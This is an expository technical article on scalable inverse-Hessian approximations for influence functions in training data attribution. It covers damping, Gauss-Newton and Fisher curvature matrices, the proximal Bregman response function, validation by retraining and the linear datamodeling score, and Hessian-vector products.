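# Scalable inverse-Hessian approximations for influence functions

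## The influence score and the inverse Hessian inside it

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for small regression problems, some with only two dozen data points. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning, where it helps trace a trained model's output to the training examples that most affected it. The wider field is called training data attribution. Researchers have used influence functions to find mislabeled examples, to explain errors and, more recently, to study language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed them for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

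The formula for the influence score contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the model. For a large network, this matrix is too large to store or invert, so the score has to be computed with an approximation to the inverse, and its value depends on which approximation is used.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Write $\theta$ for the list of all $p$ of them. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$, and training tries to minimize the average loss over $N$ training examples:

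$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

The gradient of a function, written $\nabla$, is the vector of its $p$ slopes, one for each parameter. At the minimum $\theta^\star$, the gradient of $J$ is zero. The gradients of the individual examples are usually not zero there, but they cancel out.

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Its entries measure how each slope changes as each parameter moves, so together they describe the curvature of the loss. Along an eigenvector, the Hessian acts as multiplication by the eigenvalue $\mu$, which is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The loss curves upward sharply when $\mu$ is large and positive, and is nearly flat when $\mu$ is close to zero. A negative $\mu$ means that the loss curves downward, so the point is not a minimum. The inverse $H^{-1}$ has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues $1/\mu$, so flat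 directions weigh most in it.

### From reweighting to a formula

Suppose one training example $z_m$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The objective becomes $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)$, and its minimum moves to a new place, $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

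Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, obtain the influence formula by differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$. By the chain rule, the first term gives the Hessian times $d\theta^\star/d\epsilon$, the rate at which the minimum moves. The second gives $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$ plus a term that still carries the factor $\epsilon$ and vanishes at $\epsilon=0$. That leaves

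$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

Koh and Liang derive the same expression using a Taylor expansion. They describe it as a single Newton step, which approximates the loss with a quadratic and moves the parameters to the quadratic's new minimum.

A shift in millions of parameters means little by itself. What people want to know about is a query, some output or behavior of the model expressed as a number $f(\theta)$, such as the loss on a test image or the log-probability of a particular sentence. Write $g_q=\nabla f(\theta^\star)$ for the query gradient and $g_m=\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$ for the training gradient. One more use of the chain rule gives the influence score:

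$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m.$$

From here on, the score includes the minus sign, so a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the query value. If $f$ is a test loss, a positive score marks a harmful example and a negative score a helpful one (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). If $f$ is the log-probability of a sentence, a positive score means that the example makes the sentence more likely. Other papers drop the minus sign. Hong and colleagues do so because they estimate the effect of removing an example, which reverses the change. The magnitudes agree, but comparing scores across papers requires checking the sign convention first.

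Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, and adding a second copy corresponds to $\epsilon=+1/N$. The predicted change in the query is therefore the score divided by $N$, with the sign reversed for removal. In a large dataset this change is very small, which matters when checking the prediction.

The derivation assumes that $J$ is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and that training reached that point. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights satisfies these conditions, but neural networks do not.

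### Why the exact inverse is out of reach

The first obstacle is the Hessian's size. It has $p^2$ entries, and it takes on the order of $Np^2$ operations to build and $p^3$ to invert. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian would take up about 250 megabytes at four bytes per entry. A model with a million parameters would need 4 terabytes. A model with a billion would need 4 exabytes, and inverting its Hessian would take about thirty years at $10^{18}$ operations per second.

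Even with enough memory, the Hessian may have no inverse. When a network has more parameters than its data can determine, the parameters can move in many directions with almost no effect on the loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports multiple zero and near-zero eigenvalues in the Hessian of even a toy model. A zero eigenvalue has no reciprocal, and a near-zero one has a very large reciprocal that can dominate the score. Negative eigenvalues can also appear, because practitioners usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The formula describes how a minimum moves, so it is meaningless in those directions, where there is no minimum.

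The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so that the calculation inverts $H+\lambda I$ instead of $H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue of zero becomes $\lambda$, and its inverse, $1/\lambda$, may be large but is finite. To make a negative eigenvalue positive, $\lambda$ has to exceed its magnitude. This is one reason many methods first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses. Koh and Liang tried damping on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. With $\lambda=0.01$, the predicted effects of removing each of the 100 most influential examples still correlated at 0.86 with the effects they measured by further training without that example.

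The damped inverse differs from the true one, though. A larger $\lambda$ stabilizes the calculation but biases the result toward the damped inverse (*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, 2025). In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2$ to the objective. A damped score therefore estimates how the query would change if the parameters had to stay near their trained values while adjusting to the new weights.

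Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse instead, to compare several curvature matrices without this bias. It inverts every eigenvalue whose magnitude exceeds a threshold, $10^{-4}$ in their case, and discards the rest. They acknowledge that this introduces its own bias. The pseudo-inverse also requires computing all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which is feasible only for small models.

### An example with two parameters

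Take a model with two parameters whose Hessian has eigenvalue 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. Let the query gradient and the training gradient both be $(1,1)$. Their plain dot product is 2, and each direction supplies half of it. With damping of 0.1 the calculation becomes

$$g_q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m=\frac{1}{10+0.1}+\frac{1}{0.1+0.1}\approx 0.099+5=5.099.$$

The score is therefore about −5.1, and the low-curvature direction supplies 98% of it. The balance shifts with the damping:

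| Damping | Steep direction | Flat direction | Magnitude of score | Share from flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 10.000 | 10.10 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 5.000 | 5.10 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.15 | 66% |

Damping barely changes the steep direction's contribution until $\lambda$ approaches 10, but it halves the flat direction's contribution by the time $\lambda$ reaches 0.1. Once $\lambda$ is far larger than every eigenvalue, the score is proportional to the dot product and no longer depends on the curvature.

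The sign can change as well. Suppose the training gradient is $(3,-1)$, which has the same dot product of 2 with the query gradient. At damping 0.1 the score is negative, $0.297-5\approx-4.7$, but at damping 10 it is positive, $0.150-0.099\approx0.05$. A poor estimate of one small eigenvalue, or a different choice of $\lambda$, can make a helpful example look harmful. The quality of the approximation therefore matters most in the directions that are hardest to estimate.

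Koh and Liang explain the weight on flat directions by the resistance of the other training examples. Moving the parameters along a flat direction raises the loss on those examples only slightly, so a single example can move the parameters a long way. They showed this with a logistic regression that separates images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every image with the other label harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many images with the same label turned out to be harmful.

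### Two separate costs

Computing influence scores requires multiplying the inverse curvature matrix by a vector, an operation called an inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP). It also requires a gradient for every training example under consideration.

The Hessian is symmetric, so the formula gives the same number whether the inverse multiplies the training gradient or the query gradient. With ten queries and a million training examples, applying the inverse to the query gradients takes ten IHVPs instead of a million. The standard procedure is therefore to compute $v=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_q$ once for each query and then the dot product $-v^\top g_m$ for each training example. Grosse and colleagues consider the ability to work in this order one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

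Software can compute an inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) without forming the full Hessian. It can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and iterative solvers such as LiSSA approximate the IHVP by repeating this multiplication many times. Other methods replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix that is quick to invert. With either approach, the amount of computation grows with the number of queries.

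The computation needed for training gradients grows with the dataset, and a better inverse-Hessian approximation does not reduce it. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, so scoring every example once takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training over the same data. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining text for their language models. Saving the gradients for later queries reduces computing time but uses disk space. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a billion-parameter model takes 4 gigabytes and a million of them take 4 petabytes, so such stores depend on compression.

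### Checking a score against retraining

The most direct test of an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in the query with the predicted change. Koh and Liang did this for the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence in their MNIST logistic regression, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

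The match is much worse for neural networks. Bae and colleagues deleted random MNIST examples one at a time and retrained several networks from the original starting point. The rank correlation between influence scores and measured changes in test loss was 0.01 for a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, and −0.06 for ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier. Their analysis attributed most of the mismatch to differences between retraining and what the damped formula describes. The approximate linear solve used in place of the exact inverse added little error by comparison.

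Influence is also hard to measure because training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that we should study the whole distribution of models that a dataset can produce, and that removing an example shifts this distribution. The shift from a single example is tiny compared with the spread between runs. One can average over many runs, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of them. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment that used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 more, each with one example removed.

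Leave-one-out retraining is still the direct way to check the influence formula's predictions. A good match, as in logistic regression, means that the assumptions and approximations behind the predictions all held up, but a poor match doesn't by itself show which of them failed.

Removing many examples at once produces a larger and more measurable effect, which the linear datamodeling score (LDS) relies on. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defined the LDS, building on *Datamodels* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2022), which fits a linear model that predicts a network's output from the list of examples in its training set. To compute the LDS, one draws random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of the examples, and trains a model on each. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation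 between these sums and the measured query values, averaged over queries. A value of 1 means the scores put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they do not predict the order.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough. Studies that average over random seeds need more. Hong and colleagues, for example, trained 50 models on each of 100 subsets, or 5,000 per setting, and used a small multilayer perceptron to make that many runs feasible.

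The LDS is a narrower measure than "accuracy" suggests. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions, so it cannot show whether predicted changes have the right size. The predictions are also sums of scores, so one greatly overestimated score can spoil the prediction for every subset that contains that example. Finally, the subsets commonly leave out half the data, while the derivation assumes an infinitesimal reweighting. A low LDS may mean that effects do not add up across examples, even if each score is right on its own.

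Random variation between training runs lowers the LDS too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Let $r$ be the variance from training randomness divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes, and let $R$ be the number of runs averaged for each subset. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

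$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{noise-free correlation}}{\sqrt{1+r/R}},$$

and the rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. They estimated $r$ at 3.43 for a ResNet-9 image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With five runs per subset, a method with perfect predictions would reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, against 0.98 on QNLI. An LDS of 0.5 therefore means different things on different datasets, and comparisons are safest between methods that share the same retrained models. Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise and correct for it, which reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.

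The LDS is sensitive to the choice of damping. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) raised $\lambda$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ in an influence calculation that used conjugate gradients, an iterative solver, and the LDS tripled. The LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell as $\lambda$ grew. The best settings varied between datasets and models, and finding them by retraining would take more compute than most users have. When two inverse approximations are compared at one fixed damping value, the result may therefore depend as much on the damping as on the approximations.

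### Checking a score against a more exact calculation

A cheaper kind of test involves no retraining. It compares the approximate scores, or the approximate IHVP, with the result of a slower and more exact method on the same trained model. Hong and colleagues apply an approximate inverse $\widehat{H}^{-1}$ to a training gradient $v$, multiply the result by the exact Hessian, and measure how far they land from where they started:

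$$\frac{\lVert H\widehat{H}^{-1}v-v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

An exact inverse would give zero on this test. Because the trained model stays fixed, randomness between training runs doesn't affect the result, and the test isolates the error of the approximation, which neither leave-one-out retraining nor the LDS can do. The test doesn't check the influence formula, however, so an approximation can match the exact inverse perfectly and still predict retraining badly if the formula poorly describes how the network would respond. This limit also applies to the work of Grosse and colleagues on language models. They validated their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, which keeps the model close to its current outputs and parameters, and left open how well it captures the effects of training they wanted to understand.

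## Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices in place of the Hessian

Most influence calculations on large models replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss function and drops the curvature of the network. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses a damped version on language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the Hessian this way changes what an influence score estimates, but it removes negative eigenvalues. For the usual losses, it also turns the curvature matrix into an average of products of gradients, which K-FAC needs to approximate the matrix layer by layer.

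### Splitting the Hessian

To compute the loss on a training example, the network first maps the input $x_i$ and the parameters $\theta$ to outputs $u_i(\theta)$, such as one logit (an unnormalized score) for each class. The loss function $\ell(u_i,y_i)$ then compares these outputs with the label $y_i$. The Jacobian $U_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The output error $e_i$ is the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the outputs, and $C_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ with respect to the outputs. For the squared error $\frac12\lVert u_i-y_i\rVert^2$, $e_i$ is $u_i-y_i$ and $C_i$ is the identity.

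By the chain rule, the training gradient is $U_i^\top e_i$. Differentiating once more gives two terms, because both $e_i$ and $U_i$ depend on the parameters:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i U_i^\top C_i U_i}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k [e_i]_k\,\nabla^2 u_{i,k}}_{R}.$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and $R$ is the residual. If the outputs were linear in the parameters, their second derivatives $\nabla^2 u_{i,k}$ would be zero and $H$ would equal $G$. So replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current parameters would make $G$ the exact Hessian.

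For any direction $v$, the curvature $v^\top Gv$ is an average of terms $(U_iv)^\top C_i(U_iv)$. These terms are nonnegative when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. $G$ can still have zero eigenvalues, since its rank is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. Damping is therefore necessary, but any positive $\lambda$ makes $G+\lambda I$ invertible.

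The split depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. A classifier's softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, could belong to either. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, follows earlier advice to count the softmax as part of the loss. The linear approximation then covers less of the calculation, so $G$ is slightly closer to $H$.

### When the residual is small

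Each term of the residual $R$ multiplies an output's error by that output's curvature. $R$ is small if either factor is small in every term, or if the terms cancel.

Output errors are near zero when the model fits every training example almost perfectly. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that if the curvature of each output never exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude, then no eigenvalue of $H-G$ exceeds $\beta$ times the average total output error per example. This bound can be large even at a minimum of the training loss, because individual errors can still be large there.

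Language models can't get all their errors near zero, since the next word of a text is often uncertain. But if each label occurs as often as the model predicts for a given input, the errors for that input average to zero, and so does their contribution to $R$. This requires accurate predicted probabilities and enough data for the averages to be close to their expected values.

Piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,s)$, remove part of the residual. Martens concluded that the Hessian and $G$ coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists, but Hong and colleagues give a two-parameter counterexample:

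$$u=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x).$$

The second derivatives with respect to $w_1$ alone and $w_2$ alone are both zero, but the mixed derivative equals $x$ whenever $w_1x$ is positive. The two matrices therefore agree within each layer but can differ in the entries that link layers. With smooth activations such as GELU, which are common in language models, they can also differ within layers.

With suitable initialization and a small enough learning rate, the outputs of very wide networks stay close to a linear function of the parameters throughout training. The second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters are then close to zero, however large the errors are.

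Outside these cases, $G$ can overstate or understate the curvature in a given direction, because $R$ can have eigenvalues of either sign. Hong and colleagues warn that dropping $R$ removes a source of instability but also discards potentially useful information. They add that the preference for $G$ comes from optimization research, where the goal is to train a network quickly.

Martens points out that the contributions to $G$ from different examples cannot cancel, so a subset of the data gives a more reliable estimate of $G$ than of $H$. This helps influence calculations as much as it helps optimization. He also suggests that the network's curvature changes sign often as the parameters move, which makes it a poor guide for long training steps. This is a weaker reason to ignore that curvature in influence functions, because the influence formula describes an infinitesimal step. How much ignoring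 it affects attribution therefore has to be measured.

### Why the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian

The Fisher matrix is an average of gradient products, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_i}\!\left[g(x_i,\tilde y)\,g(x_i,\tilde y)^\top\right].$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the vector of probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels for input $x_i$, and $g(x_i,\tilde y)$ is the gradient of the loss with $\tilde y$ as the label. This definition contains no second derivatives, yet $F$ equals $G$ for softmax cross-entropy.

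To see why, write the loss in terms of the logits as $\ell(u,y)=-u_y+\log\sum_c e^{u_c}$. Its gradient is $\pi-o_y$, where $o_y$ is a vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Its matrix of second derivatives is

$$C=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top,$$

which does not depend on the label. The gradient with respect to the parameters is $U_i^\top(\pi_i-o_{\tilde y})$, so each term of the Fisher matrix becomes

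$$U_i^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_i}\!\left[(\pi_i-o_{\tilde y})(\pi_i-o_{\tilde y})^\top\right]U_i.$$

When the label $\tilde y$ is sampled from the model's predicted distribution, $o_{\tilde y}$ has mean $\pi_i$, so the expectation in the middle is the covariance of $o_{\tilde y}$, $\mathrm{diag}(\pi_i)-\pi_i\pi_i^\top = C_i$. Martens shows that the same equality holds for a broad class of losses, including squared error, which corresponds to a Gaussian with fixed variance.

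The argument works only if the labels are sampled from the model's predictions. Suppose a binary classifier with a single logit assigns probability 0.9 to the positive class. The curvature of its loss with respect to the logit is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. The squared output error is 0.01 for a positive label and 0.81 for a negative one, and its average under the model's probabilities is also $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$. Using the training label instead gives just one of these two values, and if that label is positive, as the model predicts, the result is nine times too small.

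Kunstner and colleagues note that one label per input, sampled from the model's predictions, gives an unbiased estimate of $F$ and takes the same computation as using the training label. Some implementations use the model's most likely label instead, which introduces bias. With squared error, the most likely label is the model's own output, so every gradient would be zero.

To estimate $G$ for a language model, Grosse and colleagues feed in real text, sample a next token from the model's prediction at each position, and compute the gradient of the loss with the sampled tokens as labels. The samples are never fed back in, so the input is still the original text. This is the correct way to estimate $G$, even though the labels may not match the text.

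They also stress that the loss must be a sum over tokens, although many training programs use the mean. Given the text, the sampled tokens are independent and each one's gradient averages to zero, so products of gradients from different positions also average to zero. This leaves the sum of the per-token curvatures, which is $G$ for the summed loss. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens $T$ divides $G$ by $T$, but it divides a product of two gradients by $T^2$. With the mean loss and sequences of 512 tokens, the estimated curvature would therefore be 512 times too small, and a damping value chosen for $G$ would be 512 times too strong.

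### The empirical Fisher matrix

The empirical Fisher matrix uses the training labels:

$$\widehat F=\frac1N\sum_i g_i\,g_i^\top,\qquad g_i=\nabla L(z_i,\theta).$$

The name "empirical Fisher" causes confusion. Some statisticians use it for $F$ as defined above, because $F$ averages over observed inputs, and machine learning papers sometimes call $\widehat F$ simply "the Fisher".

A model with one parameter shows how the Gauss-Newton matrix differs from the Hessian. Let the output be $u=w^2$ and the loss $\frac12(u-y)^2$, with $w=1$. The output's first derivative, $2w$, and its second derivative both equal 2. The Gauss-Newton value is $2^2=4$ for any label $y$, and the Hessian adds a residual term equal to twice the output error, $2(1-y)$.

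| Label | Output error | Gradient | Hessian | Gauss-Newton and Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=1$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $y=4$ | −3 | −6 | −2 | 4 | 36 |

At $y=1$ the model fits perfectly, so the Hessian and Gauss-Newton agree, while the empirical Fisher is zero. At $y=4$ all three differ. Giving this example more weight should raise $w$ toward 2, where the output would match the label. In the influence formula, the rate of change of $w$ is minus the gradient divided by the curvature. This is +1.5 with Gauss-Newton and about +0.17 with the empirical Fisher, but −3 with the Hessian, which is the wrong direction.

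The empirical Fisher's value of zero at $y=1$ is also a problem. If a new example has gradient 1 and the damping is 0.1, the predicted rate of change is $-1/4.1\approx-0.24$ with Gauss-Newton but $-1/0.1=-10$ with the empirical Fisher.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that this failure is general. When a model can fit all its training data, the individual gradients shrink to zero and so does the empirical Fisher, but the Hessian generally doesn't. In an influence calculation, the damped matrix would approach $\lambda I$ and the score would reduce to a plain dot product of gradients.

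Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher near a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has enough data, relative to its capacity, to recover it. Defenders of the empirical Fisher often rely on this match, but good accuracy doesn't guarantee it. In the paper's logistic regression experiments, the two matrices agreed for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy but disagreed for misspecified models with at least 85% accuracy. In a separate optimization test on a linear regression, they produced almost opposite update directions. Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in virtually all cases.

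The empirical Fisher remains popular because it takes almost no extra computation when a program already computes the training gradients, and it works with objectives that have no probabilistic interpretation. Its rank is at most the number of training examples, which can make it easier to handle. Optimizers based on it also work well in practice. Kunstner and colleagues suggest this is because it measures gradient noise, which helps an optimizer take smaller steps in noisy directions.

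That explanation doesn't show that the second moment of the training gradients is a good curvature matrix for influence scores, but the matrix has other uses in attribution. Heo and colleagues use the Fisher as the curvature matrix and the second moment to choose which directions to keep in a compressed gradient store. TrackStar, a method for tracing language models' outputs to pretraining text, also uses gradient second moments.

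### What damped Gauss-Newton scores estimate

The original derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Bae and colleagues replaced the training objective with one that the final parameters always minimize, even if training stopped early. Its solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the final parameters and $u_i^s$ for the model's outputs there. With the sign convention for adding weight to an example, the PBRF is

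$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_i D_i\big(u_i(\theta),u_i^s\big)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data, and the last is the penalty on parameter changes that comes with damping. The middle term adds weight to example $z_m$. The function $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss rises above its tangent at the current output:

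$$D_i(u,u^s)=\ell(u,y_i)-\ell(u^s,y_i)-\nabla_u\ell(u^s,y_i)^\top(u-u^s).$$

The Bregman divergence is never negative when the loss is convex in the outputs, and it is zero when the outputs haven't changed. For squared error it equals $\frac12\lVert u-u^s\rVert^2$. For cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones. In both cases, minimizing it is equivalent to training on the model's old predictions instead of the original labels.

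At $\epsilon=0$ the solution is $\theta^s$. At that point, the gradient of $D_i$ with respect to the outputs is zero. This gradient plays the part of the output error in the Hessian of the new objective, so the residual term vanishes and the Hessian is exactly $G+\lambda I$. The implicit differentiation used for the original formula now gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

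In the one-parameter example with $y=4$ and $w=1$, the Bregman term replaces the label with the current output, 1, and so equals $\frac12(w^2-1)^2$. Its second derivative at $w=1$ is 4, which is the Gauss-Newton value, while the Hessian of the original loss is −2.

The damped Gauss-Newton formula is therefore the exact derivative of the PBRF, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also emphasizes. It is still a linear approximation for any finite change in weight, so *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its estimates for groups of examples against the full nonlinear PBRF rather than against retraining.

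A score computed this way estimates how the query would change if the model adjusted to one example while staying close to its current predictions and parameters. It doesn't directly estimate the result of training from scratch on different data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets its scores this way, as the response of a trained model's preferences to giving a sentence more weight.

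### How far the scores are from retraining

Bae and colleagues measured the difference by moving from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

- **Warm-start gap:** continue training from the final parameters instead of starting again from the original initialization.
- **Proximity gap:** add the penalty for moving the parameters.
- **Non-convergence gap:** replace the training loss with the Bregman term.
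- **Linearization error:** replace the PBRF with its linear approximation.
- **Solver error:** replace the exact solution of the linear problem with an estimate from LiSSA.

For each model, they deleted one randomly chosen training example and repeated this for 20 examples. They measured each step by the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data:

| Model and dataset | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
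|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The scales differ between models, so the numbers are best compared within a row. Linearization and solver error make up about 5% of the row's total for the transformer and less than 1% for the other neural networks in the table. The total is an upper bound on the distance between retraining and the influence estimate, since the steps can partly cancel.

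The small solver errors don't show that every approximate inverse is accurate enough. The models were small, and LiSSA ran for 5,000 or 10,000 iterations, with results averaged over five repeats. That is far more computation per parameter than is practical for a large language model.

The predicted changes in test loss followed the same pattern. For the multilayer perceptron on MNIST, the rank correlation with influence scores was near zero for retraining from the original initialization, 0.35 for continued training, and 0.99 for the PBRF. For ResNet-20, it was 0.09 for continued training and 0.76 for the PBRF. LeNet, a small convolutional network, had the weakest match with the PBRF, at 0.52. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 20 deletions per network.

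Part of the mismatch with continued training comes from the extra training itself, which changes the model even when no example is removed. To remove this effect, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. This raised the rank correlation with influence scores on MNIST from −0.14 to 0.53. These scores used the damped Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and their rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.81.

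The gaps also depend on the setup. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced all five. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error, which matters for the LDS because its subsets contain only half the training data.

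Whether the PBRF is a good substitute for retraining depends on the purpose. It seems adequate for finding bad labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training examples, then ranked all the examples by the PBRF's estimate of each one's influence on its own loss. Over 80% of the mislabeled examples were in the top 20% of the ranking, and influence functions performed similarly. The PBRF is less suited to explaining how a model acquired an ability. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganizations of a model's internal representations, because the PBRF describes only small changes around the finished model.

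## Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

Koh and Liang brought two solvers to influence functions, conjugate gradients and LiSSA. Both need only matrix-vector products with the Hessian or the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Neither assumes any special structure in the curvature, so both can approach the exact damped answer with enough computation. That makes them useful for checking approximations that use less computation, but a single query can require thousands of products.

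### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

The product of the Hessian with a vector $d$ is the rate at which the gradient changes along $d$:

$$Hd=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\nabla J(\theta+rd)-\nabla J(\theta)}{r}.$$

The simplest estimate uses a small $r$ and two gradient calculations. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, warned that this loses precision. The formula is accurate only when $r$ is small, but then adding the tiny step to much larger parameters rounds away digits of $d$, and subtracting two nearly equal gradients loses more precision.

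Pearlmutter instead differentiated the gradient calculation. Each line of the program that computes the gradient gets a companion line, derived with the product and chain rules, that computes how fast that line's result changes as the parameters move along $d$.

Take a network with two weights, output $u=w_1w_2$ and loss $\frac12u^2$. Its gradient has components $g_1=uw_2$ and $g_2=uw_1$. Writing a dot for the rate of change along $d=(d_1,d_2)$, the companion lines are

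$$\dot u=d_1w_2+w_1d_2,\qquad \dot g_1=\dot u\,w_2+u\,d_2,\qquad \dot g_2=\dot u\,w_1+u\,d_1.$$

At $w=(1,2)$ and $d=(1,0)$, both $u$ and $\dot u$ equal 2, so the product is $(4,4)$. This is the first column of the Hessian, obtained without computing the second. The method is exact apart from rounding, takes about as much computation as a gradient, and needs storage proportional to $p$ instead of $p^2$.

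Modern software generates the companion lines automatically. It can also take the dot product of the gradient with $d$ and backpropagate through that number, which gives the same result but keeps more intermediate values in memory. In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, a post on the ICLR conference blog, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed these methods on an image classifier (ResNet-34), a vision transformer and BERT. With the JAX library, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch 2.1, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, possibly because the PyTorch functions used were new and did not all work with its compiler.

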